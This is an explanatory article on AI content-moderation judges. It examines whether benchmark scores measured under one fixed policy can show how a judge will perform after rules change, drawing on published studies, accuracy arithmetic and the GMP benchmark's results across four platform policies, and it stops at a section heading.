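# Can fixed-policy moderation benchmarks show that an AI judge will cope when the rules change?

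## How an AI judge gets its rules and how it is tested

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and acting on the posts that break them. Platforms first automated it with keyword filters and hash matching, which catch exact copies of known material but miss slightly altered versions. They later adopted machine-learning classifiers and now use large language models (LLMs), which can take a written rule as input and apply it to a post. An AI judge is a model that decides whether content violates a policy, meaning the set of moderation rules in force on a platform or in a community at a given time.

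An AI judge's verdict depends on the policy as much as on the post. For example, the video comment "The guy in this video has a face like a boiled potato" insults someone's physical appearance, but it breaks the rules only if the policy forbids such insults. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides policies for four settings. Each policy lists forbidden behaviours paired with targets and allows everything else.

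| Setting | What the policy forbids | Correct verdict on the comment |
|---|---|---|
| News livestream comments | Hate over nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination over socioeconomic class; immoral behaviour of any kind | Allow |
| Esports live chat | Hate over sexual orientation or religion; insults about gender; discrimination over disability | Allow |
| Shopping reviews | Insults of any kind; immoral behaviour of any kind; hate over nationality or sexual orientation | Remove |
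| Coding forum | Prejudice over gender or nationality; insults about physical appearance; hate of any kind | Remove |

Had the commenter gone for the man's intelligence instead, only the shopping site would forbid the remark.

### Where the rules sit

Many AI judges carry their rules in their weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Policy staff turn the rules into guidelines, annotators label posts by those guidelines, and engineers train a model to reproduce the labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the long-standing industry approach. For the coding forum's ban on insults about looks, such a model is trained on mocking comments that annotators marked for removal. It learns to flag similar comments without ever seeing the written rule.

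If the forum later decides to tolerate such jokes, those labels become wrong. Someone has to find and correct them before engineers can retrain the model, check it and put it back into service. Palla and colleagues call relabelling old data "often impractical". *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a team at Meta, puts retraining at several days to weeks. The wait is longer when experts have to supply the labels. According to PPC Land's trade-press article *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*, collecting a few thousand expert annotations takes several months and costs about ten times as much as usual labelling.

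The rules can instead go in the prompt, the text that an operator sends to a language model with each request. The forum puts its policy above the potato comment and asks whether the comment violates it. A judge that is given the current rules each time it makes a decision is called a policy-conditioned judge. To change the rules, the forum edits the policy text, and the judge gets the new version with the next comment, without anyone relabeling data or retraining the model.

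The remaining way to give an AI judge its rules is through a library of decided cases. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. One model, trained once and then frozen, reduces each post to its suspicious phrases, core claim, topic and manner of expression. A second frozen model turns that summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for posts with similar meaning. The system then finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000 that human moderators have already decided. Each of the 16 counts as a vote for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own similarity threshold, which is higher if the risk in that case is only implicit. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case passes its threshold, the post goes to a human.

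This procedure doesn't use the text of the policy. When the rules change, moderators collect some representative posts, search the library for similar cases by embedding and by keyword, and review the results by hand, changing labels and recorded reasons where the revision requires it. A coding forum that dropped its rule on looks would search for old insults about faces and relabel them "allow", so the next potato comment would have neighbours with the new label. The work grows with the number of affected cases, and any case the search misses still counts towards decisions with its old label.

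Real systems mix these arrangements, so one store of rules can override another. Chen and colleagues built a judge that retrieves the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples from a library and passes them to a fine-tuned language model for a decision. Operators can update the library within minutes to hours. To test whether the model followed the library, the team swapped all its "safe" and "unsafe" labels, removed the explanations, and ran the test set again. The verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The team attributes the gap to safety training in the underlying Llama 3 model, which had memorised unsafe content. No platform would revise its rules this drastically, so the percentages do not carry over to ordinary use, but in this test the model's weights mostly overrode the library when it labelled unsafe content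 as safe.

### Static benchmarks and their scores

An operator tests a judge by running it on posts that have a gold label, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. These labels come from people, models or both. Lu and colleagues used 20 expert moderators, rechecked a random tenth of their work blind in each round, and sent the work back unless agreement exceeded 95%. Dong and colleagues had three language models vote and brought in a human expert when all three disagreed.

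In a static benchmark, every item has one gold label, and all the labels come from one unchanging policy. Dong and colleagues classify three existing test sets for harmful text, ChineseHarm-Bench, STATE ToxiCN and THOS, as static. If a static benchmark used the coding forum's rules, the potato comment's only label would be "remove". That label depends on the policy as well as the comment, which is easy to miss when the policy never changes.

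Suppose the forum tests a judge on 100 posts, of which 20 break its rules:

| | Judge removes | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Policy allows | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here $16/24 \approx 67\%$. Recall is the share of forbidden posts that the judge caught, $16/20 = 80\%$. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

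$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.667 \times 0.8}{0.667 + 0.8} \approx 73\%$$

The false positive rate is the share of allowed posts that the judge removed, $8/80 = 10\%$.

The 8 posts in the lower left are cases of over-restriction, where the judge acts against content that the policy in force allows. The 4 in the upper right are cases of under-enforcement, where forbidden content stays up. Precision and the false positive rate count the same 8 mistakes against different totals, which matters when the mix of posts changes. On a forum where only 10 posts in 1,000 break the rules, a judge with the same recall and false positive rate would correctly remove 8 posts and wrongly remove 99, so its precision would fall to about 7%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also misleads. It is 88% in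 the table, but a judge that allowed everything would score 80% without catching any forbidden posts.

Many judges produce a probability, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which a post is removed. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision but lowers recall. *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023), from LinkedIn, therefore fixes precision at 95%, to spare users and reviewers false alarms, and reports the resulting recall.

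All these figures are calculated by treating the gold labels as correct. If the coding forum starts to allow insults about looks, the potato comment moves from the upper row of the table to the lower one, and the same judge gets a different score.

### What can change

A policy change is a revision of the rules that changes the correct verdict on some unchanged content. For example, the esports chat forbids only insults about gender. If its operator tightens the rule to ban insults about looks as well, the correct verdict on the potato comment changes from "allow" to "remove". If the shopping site, which bans all insults, loosens its rule to ban only insults about gender, the correct verdict changes from "remove" to "allow".

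A new exemption also turns removals into permissions, but it leaves the rule standing and carves a described class of posts out of it. Suppose the shopping site goes on forbidding insults and exempts remarks about actors in a seller's own advertisements. The verdict on the comment now hangs on who the guy in the video is, which under the old rule made no difference. Content-safety experts wrote four exemptions for Lu and colleagues, to simulate a revision of a policy on antagonism between men and women. They cover:

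- painful feelings without hostility, such as missing someone or regretting a lost relationship;
- constructive views, such as encouragement to solve problems between men and women amicably;
- legal education and advice on avoiding risks, as long as the post does not tie it to real events or public controversies;
- factual discussion of one individual that does not generalise to a whole gender.

Two of the four are conditional, so a judge that learned only "legal education is fine now" would allow posts that the revised policy still forbids.

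Sometimes a platform adds a new category to its policy. The news site, for example, has no rule on insults. If it adopts one, it must remove the comment, but a judge with its rules in its weights was not trained on any posts with the new label.

Rewording a rule without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. If the coding forum replaces "insults about physical appearance are forbidden" with "do not mock how people look", the potato comment is still a violation. This is not a policy change by the definition above, but a test should include such rewordings to catch a judge that reverses its verdict every time a rule is edited. Such a judge could do well on a test that only tightened and loosened rules.

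The correct verdict can also vary with the setting, such as the community, the speaker or the purpose, even when nobody has revised the rules. This is called context dependence. The four policies at the start of this section are one example. Another is a user who repeats the potato comment in order to report it, if the policy allows that. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes images that one policy permits and a stricter, family-safe policy blocks. For a policy-conditioned judge, a new setting differs little from a revised rule, because both put a different text in the prompt. The difference is large for a judge with its rules in its weights, because annotators can label examples from all four communities before training starts, but a revision comes afterwards. New communities and new rules keep appearing on Lemmy, the federated network of forums that *Asking For It* (2025) discusses, so the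 two kinds of change occur together there.

What users post changes as well. Once the coding forum enforces its rule, commenters may post a potato emoji instead of writing about faces. The policy and the verdicts on old comments stay the same, but the judge now meets posts unlike those it learned from. Mullick and colleagues list this drift and policy updates as separate problems in production. New examples labeled under the old rules can help with drift, but they don't help when the policy is revised and might even reinforce a rule the platform has dropped.

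### From yes/no questions to the policy in the prompt

Before language models could take in a whole policy, engineers tried to build systems that could handle policy revisions. One approach was to break the policy into questions. Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos (2021), in *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering*, did this with government policies. They found that annotators agreed more and worked faster, which largely made up for the extra annotation required.

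Mullick and colleagues applied the idea to social media. They treat a policy as a set of themes, each with a yes/no question, and a decision logic that combines the answers. Their example is a commercial-spam policy that forbids the sale of human body parts, recreational drugs and cryptocurrency investments. A post is spam if it promotes or sells something and the answer to at least one theme question is yes. If the platform later permits cryptocurrency and forbids advertising for prescription drugs, it deletes one question and adds another. The model, which takes a question and a post together and returns the probability of "yes", does not change. To save computing time, the system first checks whether the post is trying to sell anything forbidden, and goes through the themes only if the answer is yes.

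The team compared the question method with an ordinary classifier that labels posts as spam or clear. Both used BERT or a similar language model, small by today's standards. With all 17 themes of the spam policy in the training data, recall at 95% precision averaged 48.17% for the question method and 41.36% for the classifier. The team then simulated a policy revision by training the models on some themes and testing them on others they had not seen. Recall fell to 11.38% for the classifier and 33.68% for the question method, which did much better but still missed about two thirds of the violations in the new themes. Results varied by theme. One model found only 27% of the violations in the new theme of fabricated items, though every post it flagged there was a real violation. For human body parts, it found 21% of the violations, and two in three of its flags were wrong.

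The simulation covered only the addition of new categories. Dropping a theme requires no extra work from the model, because whoever maintains the decision logic can stop counting the answer for that theme. Adding an exemption is harder, because someone has to turn its condition into another question for the model to answer. The team did not simulate any revision of its hate-speech policy, which it regarded as usually static.

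With larger language models, the cutting-up became optional. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) describes the simplest method, in which the operator writes a policy document and gives it to the model with the text to classify. Dave Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti had led the civic-integrity product team at Meta. They expected such a judge to be quicker to redirect under new rules than a large team of human labellers. In practice they found it brittle, with a tendency to "lose the plot" in longer instructions. Much of their advice concerns the form of the document. Headings and bold type helped, as did putting a category's exclusions before its inclusions. The order of the categories also mattered, because the model tended to sort a post into the first one that fitted.

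Palla and colleagues at Spotify named the arrangement policy-as-prompt and tested how much the form of the policy affects accuracy. They used 2,115 playlist requests typed by users of a music platform and labelled by its moderators. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several versions: with altered punctuation, in bullet points and sections, shortened, padded out, and rewritten for human annotators. Accuracy differed between versions, although they all carried much the same information and the rewording should have made no difference. It was highest for the version with bullet points and sections and lowest for the padded one.

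Two versions of the prompt scored almost the same but led to different verdicts on some of the same requests. Average accuracy was 78.90% with altered punctuation and 78.97% with shortened phrasing, a gap well within chance. Such disagreement despite similar accuracy is called predictive multiplicity. On the coding forum, an editor who tidied up the commas could bring the potato comment back without changing the benchmark score. The experiment used one small model on one kind of text, so it doesn't show how far stronger models share the fault.

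Palla and colleagues also added facts and examples to the policy step by step, much as guidelines grow on a real platform. Accuracy rose on average, but unevenly across categories. An operator cannot tell from the prompt whether the model interprets a rule as its author intended. The usual check is to compare the model's verdicts with human ones, which requires posts that people have labelled under that rule.

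Putting the policy in the prompt therefore removes the need for new training labels but not for new test labels. A platform can edit its rules and have a judge applying them within hours, but its gold labels, and the score it used to choose the judge, still come from the old policy. What can the platform infer from that score about the judge's verdicts under the revised rules, or on the same comment in a setting with different rules?

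## What a benchmark score can certify

A benchmark score certifies something about an AI judge when it supports a claim with a stated scope, margin of error and level of confidence. The scope covers the content, the labelling rule and how the operator ran the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, similarly recommends stating the intended interpretation, the population, the test protocol and the decision the score will inform before interpreting a score difference as a difference in ability. The survey adds that a test can return the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is supposed to measure.

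Suppose the coding forum draws 2,000 posts at random from last month's traffic and labels them under its current policy, and a judge gets 95% of them right. The standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{2000}} \approx 0.005$$

About 19 in 20 such samples give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy. The forum can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the judge is between 94% and 96% accurate on posts like last month's, under last month's rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of result a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source.

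The one-point margin applies only to accuracy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. At that rate, the forum's 2,000 posts would include 54 violations, and a recall of 80% measured on those 54 would have a margin of about 11 points either way.

None of this arithmetic involves the revised policy. To get from the old score to the new rules, the forum has to add four premises:

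1. The gold labels are right under the old policy.
2. Future posts resemble the test posts.
3. The judge scored well by applying the rule, and not by recognising content that platforms usually ban.
4. That skill carries over to rules the judge has not seen.

Good evidence for each premise may not combine into good evidence for the conclusion. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that one study may end with a different population, system or outcome from the one the next study starts with. The forum might show that a judge applies its present rules well to forum posts, and someone else might show that language models follow new rules in customer-service chats. Both findings could be sound without showing whether the judge can apply new rules to forum posts.

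### Are the gold labels right?

Careful annotators often agree, but not always. Two members of Majumdar's team labelled every post independently, and a third settled the disagreements. The two labellers' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.813. The team agreed less with Bluesky. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, they judged only 83.7% unsafe, and they judged 34.6% unsafe in a sample of similar posts that Bluesky had left alone. A benchmark that used Bluesky's decisions as gold labels would count many of these annotators' verdicts as mistakes.

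Annotators agree less when the rule requires interpretation. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had five people label 200 texts under three criteria. Pairs of annotators agreed on 70% of verdicts about offensive wording, 71% about hostile intent and 83% about usable instructions for harm. The team chose many of the texts because the criteria conflicted on them, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary posts.

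Labels from models carry a different risk. Dong and colleagues chose gold labels by a majority vote of three models, so a mistake that two models shared became the gold label. They also tested two of those models, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4, on the finished benchmark, where repeating such a mistake would count as a correct answer.

Even random label errors can lower a judge's score. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores about 90.5%.

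The premise that the benchmark's labels are correct is the easiest to defend. In practice, a policy means what a platform's trained moderators decide it means after review, so the platform can get the labels nearly right by paying for second opinions. Random label errors also lower the scores of all good judges, so they distort comparisons between judges less than they distort each judge's own score.

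### Will future posts resemble the test posts?

Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6. All four had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, but between 0.41 and 0.60 on random posts. The scores differ mainly because the mix of posts differs. In the labelled set, 83.7% of posts are unsafe, so a judge that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.91, and 0.92 is barely better. On the random posts, flagging everything would give about 0.05.

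The mix of posts can also change over time. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the team attributes such falls to changes in language and culture. But another of the models, FLAN-T5-small, appears to have labelled every post as not hateful, and its scores imply that the hateful share of the sample dropped from about half to under a third. If GPT-4o's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their 2017 values, that drop alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63, leaving only about 0.03 of the 0.16 fall for changes in language and culture to explain.

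Scores fall further when the posts come from a different source. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) compared eight publicly available toxicity classifiers. The best one was right on 83.4% of test items from the dataset it was trained on, but only 58.1% of items from DynaHate, a dataset designed to challenge such models. The two datasets also had different annotators and definitions, so the drop combines the effects of new content and new rules.

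A platform can defend this premise by drawing a fresh sample of its own traffic every month, since recent traffic is a fair guide to the next few weeks. It can also report recall and the false positive rate, which do not shift merely because violations become rarer. But a policy change makes the premise harder to maintain, because users respond to the change. Once the coding forum allows jokes about faces, it will probably get more of them, including kinds that nobody posted while they were banned.

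### Did the judge apply the rule?

A judge can reach the right verdict on the potato comment either by checking it against the forum's ban on insults about looks or by flagging anything that sounds nasty. Reynolds compares this ambiguity to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they imply different colours for the first emerald examined after that date. In the same way, "applies the forum's rule" and "flags what platforms usually ban" can both fit every verdict in a static benchmark. Adding more posts of the same kind, labelled under the same policy, may never show which description is correct.

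A toy example by Zhang and colleagues shows how a judge can get a decent score even if its verdicts don't change with the rule. Suppose a judge removes the same three posts under either of two rules. Each rule forbids two of the posts, and only one post breaks both. The judge is right on two of the three posts under either rule, which looks like moderate skill, but it is right under both rules on only one.

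The team found signs of the problem in real models. Many moderation benchmarks merge several criteria into one label. On Civil Comments, a set of public comments labelled for toxicity, Gemini-2.5-Pro caught 92% of the comments that were unsafe under the merged label. When the team told it to flag only hostile intent, it caught 25% of the comments labelled as having it. Its accuracy was still 92%, because few comments had that label. The labels for hostile intent came from a formula applied to GPT-4.1's ratings of each text, and in the check with human annotators, the majority agreed with the labels 84% of the time. Some of the missed comments, though probably not most, may therefore be labelling errors.

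There is evidence that models use the policy text. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed enforcement rules to short definitions of each harm, the models flagged roughly half as many random posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. A judge that ignored the text would have shown no such change. A high score is also better evidence that a model is using the policy when the policy is unusual. The esports chat's rules allow most insults, so a model could hardly score well under them by flagging whatever sounds nasty, though it might do well without using the rules if someone had trained it on that chat's labels. A shortcut that gives the right verdicts under the current policy does no harm until that policy changes.

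### Does the skill carry over to new rules?

The forum tested its judge on 2,000 posts but only one policy. The one-point margin of error describes how much the score would vary between samples of posts, but estimating how much it would vary between policies would require testing more than one.

A benchmark can also barely test some of the rules within a single policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to support their verdicts with excerpts from the 177 rules in Bluesky's policy. On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. A model's citations are weak evidence of what produced its verdict, and some rules may not have applied to any of the posts. Either way, the score depends mostly on the rules that come up often. If the platform edits a rule that rarely comes up, the benchmark will have barely tested whether the judge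 could apply even the old version.

Some models seem to lose the ability to apply new rules at all. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise fixed categories of harm, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. The older classifiers that Mullick and colleagues trained also had lower recall on themes that were not in their training data. Dong and colleagues report lower scores under changing rules than in static tests.

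The best defence of fixed-policy benchmarks applies to general-purpose models that get the policy in the prompt. Developers train these models to follow many kinds of instructions. If a model never saw the forum's old policy in training, that policy was as new to it during the test as the revised one will be. On this view, the old score measures the skill the forum will need, at least for revisions that resemble the old rules in length, difficulty and subject. The argument is weaker when a new rule allows something the model learned to treat as harmful, because the test on the old policy may never have checked whether the model would follow such a rule.

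### The frozen judge

The worst case for the last two premises is a frozen judge, an idealised judge whose verdicts stay the same when the policy changes. A model whose rules are stored in its weights behaves this way until someone retrains it.

Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy under the old policy, and let $f$ be the share of posts whose correct verdict flips, from "remove" to "allow" or the other way round. Assume that the judge's errors are independent of flipping, meaning that it was as accurate on the posts that flip as on the rest. Among the posts that do not flip, it is still right at rate $a$. Among those that do, it is now right only where it used to be wrong, which happens at rate $1-a$. Its new accuracy is therefore

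$$a' = (1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a) = a - f(2a-1)$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, this gives $0.95 - 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.86$. The next table shows these figures for 1,000 posts and adds a judge that reads the revised rules and applies them as accurately as it applied the old ones.

| | Right on the 900 unchanged posts | Right on the 100 flipped posts | Accuracy under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
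| Frozen judge | 855 | 5 | 86% |
| Rule-reading judge | 855 | 95 | 95% |

The frozen judge still scores 86% overall, but it gets 95% of the flipped posts wrong, and those are the posts that the platform revised its policy to treat differently. This calculation applies only when there are two possible verdicts. With three or more, a verdict that was wrong under the old rules can also be wrong under the new ones, so the judge might do even worse on the flipped posts.

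Under the old policy both judges score 95%, and they could even give the same verdict on every test post. The operator cannot use the old test to tell them apart, however many posts it contains, because they differ only in what they would do under different rules, and the test keeps the rules fixed.

The assumption about independent errors is often unrealistic. Many revisions move a boundary, and judges tend to make more errors near boundaries. Suppose the coding forum narrows its ban on insults about looks so that it covers only cruel ones. The posts that flip are the mild jokes, which were hard to judge in the first place. If $b$ is the judge's old accuracy on the posts that flip, the formula becomes

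$$a' = a - f(2b-1)$$

With $b = 0.70$, the frozen judge's accuracy falls only to 91%, and it is right on 30% of the flipped posts. In the extreme case, where all its old errors are on posts that flip, $b = 0.50$ and its accuracy stays at 95%, although it gets half of the flipped posts wrong. So a steady score after a revision would not prove that the judge was applying the new rule. A rule-reading judge would probably struggle with mild jokes too and might get 70% of them right, which would make the gap between the two judges smaller than in the table.

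If the forum drops its rule on looks altogether, the flipped posts include the plainest insults, which the judge caught almost every time under the old rule, so $b$ is close to 1. The frozen judge then gets almost all the flipped posts wrong and loses nearly the full ten points.

Errors cluster only partly near boundaries. Gomez and colleagues found that classifiers contradicted each other more often on texts that had also divided human annotators, but sometimes did so on texts where the annotators had been unanimous. *The Gray Area* (2026), which examines disagreement among Reddit moderators, calls borderline trolling and subtle violations a blind spot for language models. The support for that claim is weak, because its statistical model showed no significant effect for borderline content.

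### Why equal scores can hide different judges

Two judges that each get 95% of 2,000 posts right make 100 errors each. Their disagreement can range from zero posts, if they make the same errors, to 200 posts, or 10%, if none of their errors coincide. The old scores do not set this limit on disagreement under revised rules.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The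 copies had learned different things, and the differences did not show up on the ordinary test. If the pixelated images had only been harder, every copy should have lost about the same amount of accuracy.

Gomez and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the public original. On 34.2% of the texts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite verdicts. The paper's comparison to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases overstates the disagreement, because the share of texts with at least one dissenting model can only grow as more models are added. Two models disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average, and on a contested text the split was typically about five against thirty. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes a similar point about models that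 predict reoffending. Many equally good models may exist, but their predictions can overlap so much that they disagree far less than in the worst case. Even so, the verdict on a contested post depends on which of the 35 toxicity models the platform deploys.

More recent work finds the same pattern in language models, without any retraining. Operators often save money by putting many posts into one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave five small open models the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. On harmful comments and short exam answers, 11–22% of the decisions changed. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items changed far fewer. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, stayed within about three points of its value for items judged one at a time. With somewhat larger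 models, 6–15% of decisions changed. On star ratings for reviews, an easy task, fewer than 4% of the small models' decisions changed.

Xie and Alanwar explain how so many decisions can change while the aggregate score hardly moves. They treat each decision as a hidden score that the model compares with a cut-off, and the other items in the batch as a small random shift in that score. The shift can move items near the cut-off across it, but crossings in opposite directions roughly cancel out in the aggregate. With the cut-off at the median, 4.5% of decisions flip when the shift accounts for 1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and 14.4% flip when it accounts for 10%. If an operator tests a judge one post at a time and then deploys it in batches, the certificate therefore no longer covers how the judge is used, even if the policy, the posts and the model stay the same.

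Models with equal scores can also differ in how many posts they wrongly flag. Of the four models with an F1 of 0.92 on the moderated Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 15 of the 1,000 random posts and GPT-5.6 about 35, judging by their precision and recall. Their recall was 67% and 58%, a difference of two or three posts that could easily be chance. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compares a cheap moderation model with 14 frontier models and finds its accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of all but the strongest. The models differed in calibration, which is how well a stated probability matches the actual frequency of violations. Calibration matters to a platform that, for example, automatically removes posts rated above 90% and sends less certain ones to a human.

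These experiments give reason to doubt that judges with equal scores are interchangeable. None of the experiments included a rule change, so they do not measure how far such judges would diverge after one.

### Level, ranking and drop

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language-model benchmarks, treats how well a test predicts future performance as one part of the test's validity. A platform that is about to change its rules might want to predict how accurate a judge will be under the new rules, how several judges will rank, or how far a judge's score will drop. A benchmark that helps predict one of these may be useless for predicting another.

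The level is the hardest to predict. It depends on the share of posts that flip, which the platform cannot know until it has written the revision and checked it against real posts. This is true even for a frozen judge, whose behaviour is completely known. For any other judge, the level also depends on how well the judge takes in the new rule.

A benchmark's ranking of judges can hold after a rule change even if their scores do not. If all the candidates are frozen and their errors are independent of which posts flip, the formula predicts the same order as long as fewer than half of the posts flip. The gaps shrink, so with 10% of posts flipped, a five-point lead becomes a four-point lead. The order can reverse if some candidates are frozen and others read the rules. At the same 10%, a frozen judge that scored 97% would fall to about 88%, behind a rule-reading judge that scored 93% both before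 and after the change.

Evidence is mixed on whether models keep their benchmark rankings when conditions change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the order of their 20 models on four static hate-speech benchmarks with their order on two tests of changing language, one using posts from successive years and the other using newly coined words. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, ran from −0.31 to 0.19. With only 20 models, the uncertainty is large. Every 90% interval includes zero, and one reaches 0.53. The tests also changed the language but not the rules. However, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier work in which rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with the models' general capability. If following an unfamiliar rule also depends on general capability, a much stronger model should usually stay ahead of a much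 weaker one. Platforms more often have to choose between close competitors, and the ranking is less reliable there. Among the 50 near-identical image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted ones, and every confidence interval included zero.

When the rules change, a frozen judge with a higher old score loses more accuracy. If its old accuracy is $a$ and the correct label flips for a fraction $f$ of posts, its accuracy drops by $f(2a-1)$. With 10% of posts flipped, a judge at 95% loses nine points, a judge at 80% loses six, and a judge at 50% loses none, so a small drop alone doesn't show that a judge is good. For a judge that reads the rules, the drop could be zero whatever its old score.

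To measure the drop, the platform needs labels under the revised policy for at least the posts that the revision affects. If the judge has its rules in its weights and the platform kept its verdict on each test post, the platform can relabel the affected posts and recompute the score without running the judge again. The platform has to rerun a policy-conditioned judge on the test posts with the new policy in its prompt.

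## Applying new rules against a learned sense of harm

A tester can check whether a judge can apply unfamiliar rules by putting several policies in its prompt and labelling the same posts under each one. Dong and colleagues did this with the four settings in which the potato comment gets different verdicts: the news livestream, the esports chat, the shopping site and the coding forum. They concluded that language models learn a general sense of harm from safety training and apply it even when the policy permits the content. If so, a judge's high score under an ordinary policy is weak evidence that it will apply a permissive one correctly.

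### The GMP benchmark

The team started from public datasets of hate speech, stereotypes and everyday moral judgments, and removed garbled and duplicate texts. They then had xAI's Grok-3 model merge short texts on related topics so that a single post would break several rules. People checked a tenth of the merged posts. Three models, DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and GPT-4o, labelled the resulting pool of about 5,150 posts.

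The team also used these three models' votes to rate each post's difficulty. A post was easy if all three agreed on the label, medium if two did, and hard if none did. In each test, 30% of the posts were harmless, 20% easy, 20% medium and 30% hard. Real traffic presumably contains far fewer posts on which three strong models all disagree, so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating accuracy on a platform.

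Task A, the first of the benchmark's two parts, is a static test of 1,400 posts. The model gets 12 categories, such as insults, drug abuse and attacks on a religion, and has to list every category that applies. Of the 980 posts that break a rule, 81% break more than one. The main score is micro F1, which pools all the labels, so common categories count most. Macro F1 gives each category the same weight.

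In Task B, the model labels each of 2,000 posts safe or unsafe. The prompt marks each of the policy's behaviours and targets as permitted or forbidden and includes an instruction to allow everything else. The team reran its labelling procedure under each of four policies, so every post has four gold labels. The team wrote these policies for the benchmark, so the models had not been trained on them.

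Dong and colleagues tested more than 20 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4. Developers have since released several newer generations, which may behave differently. The tested models included all three labelling models, one of which was GPT-4o.

### Lower scores under permissive policies

On Task A, the models found common violations and missed rare ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a micro F1 of 0.79 but a macro F1 of 0.54. False alarms on harmless posts were uncommon, with many models leaving more than 93% of them alone. On Task B, Grok-3 mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 had the highest average F1. The team published more detailed results for six models, which it chose to cover strong, middling and weak performance on Task A:

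| Model | Task A, micro F1 | Task B, average F1 | News | Esports | Shopping | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0.835 | 0.611 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.826 | 0.604 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.782 | 0.585 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.774 | 0.606 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.770 | 0.545 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
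| Qwen3-30B | 0.702 | 0.543 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

All six models scored lower on Task B than on Task A. The team takes this as evidence that models struggle when the rules change, but the tasks also use different posts and are scored differently. Task A asks for a list of categories and scores each one separately, whereas Task B scores one verdict per post. To isolate the effect of new rules, the team would have needed to ask for the same kind of verdict on the same posts under a familiar policy.

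The shopping site comes closest to that. Like many platforms, it forbids insults and immoral behaviour of any kind. The six models averaged 0.76 there, compared with 0.78 on Task A. The scores are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that an unfamiliar policy is a problem in itself. The low scores come from the other three settings, all of which permit ordinary insults.

### Does safety training override the rule?

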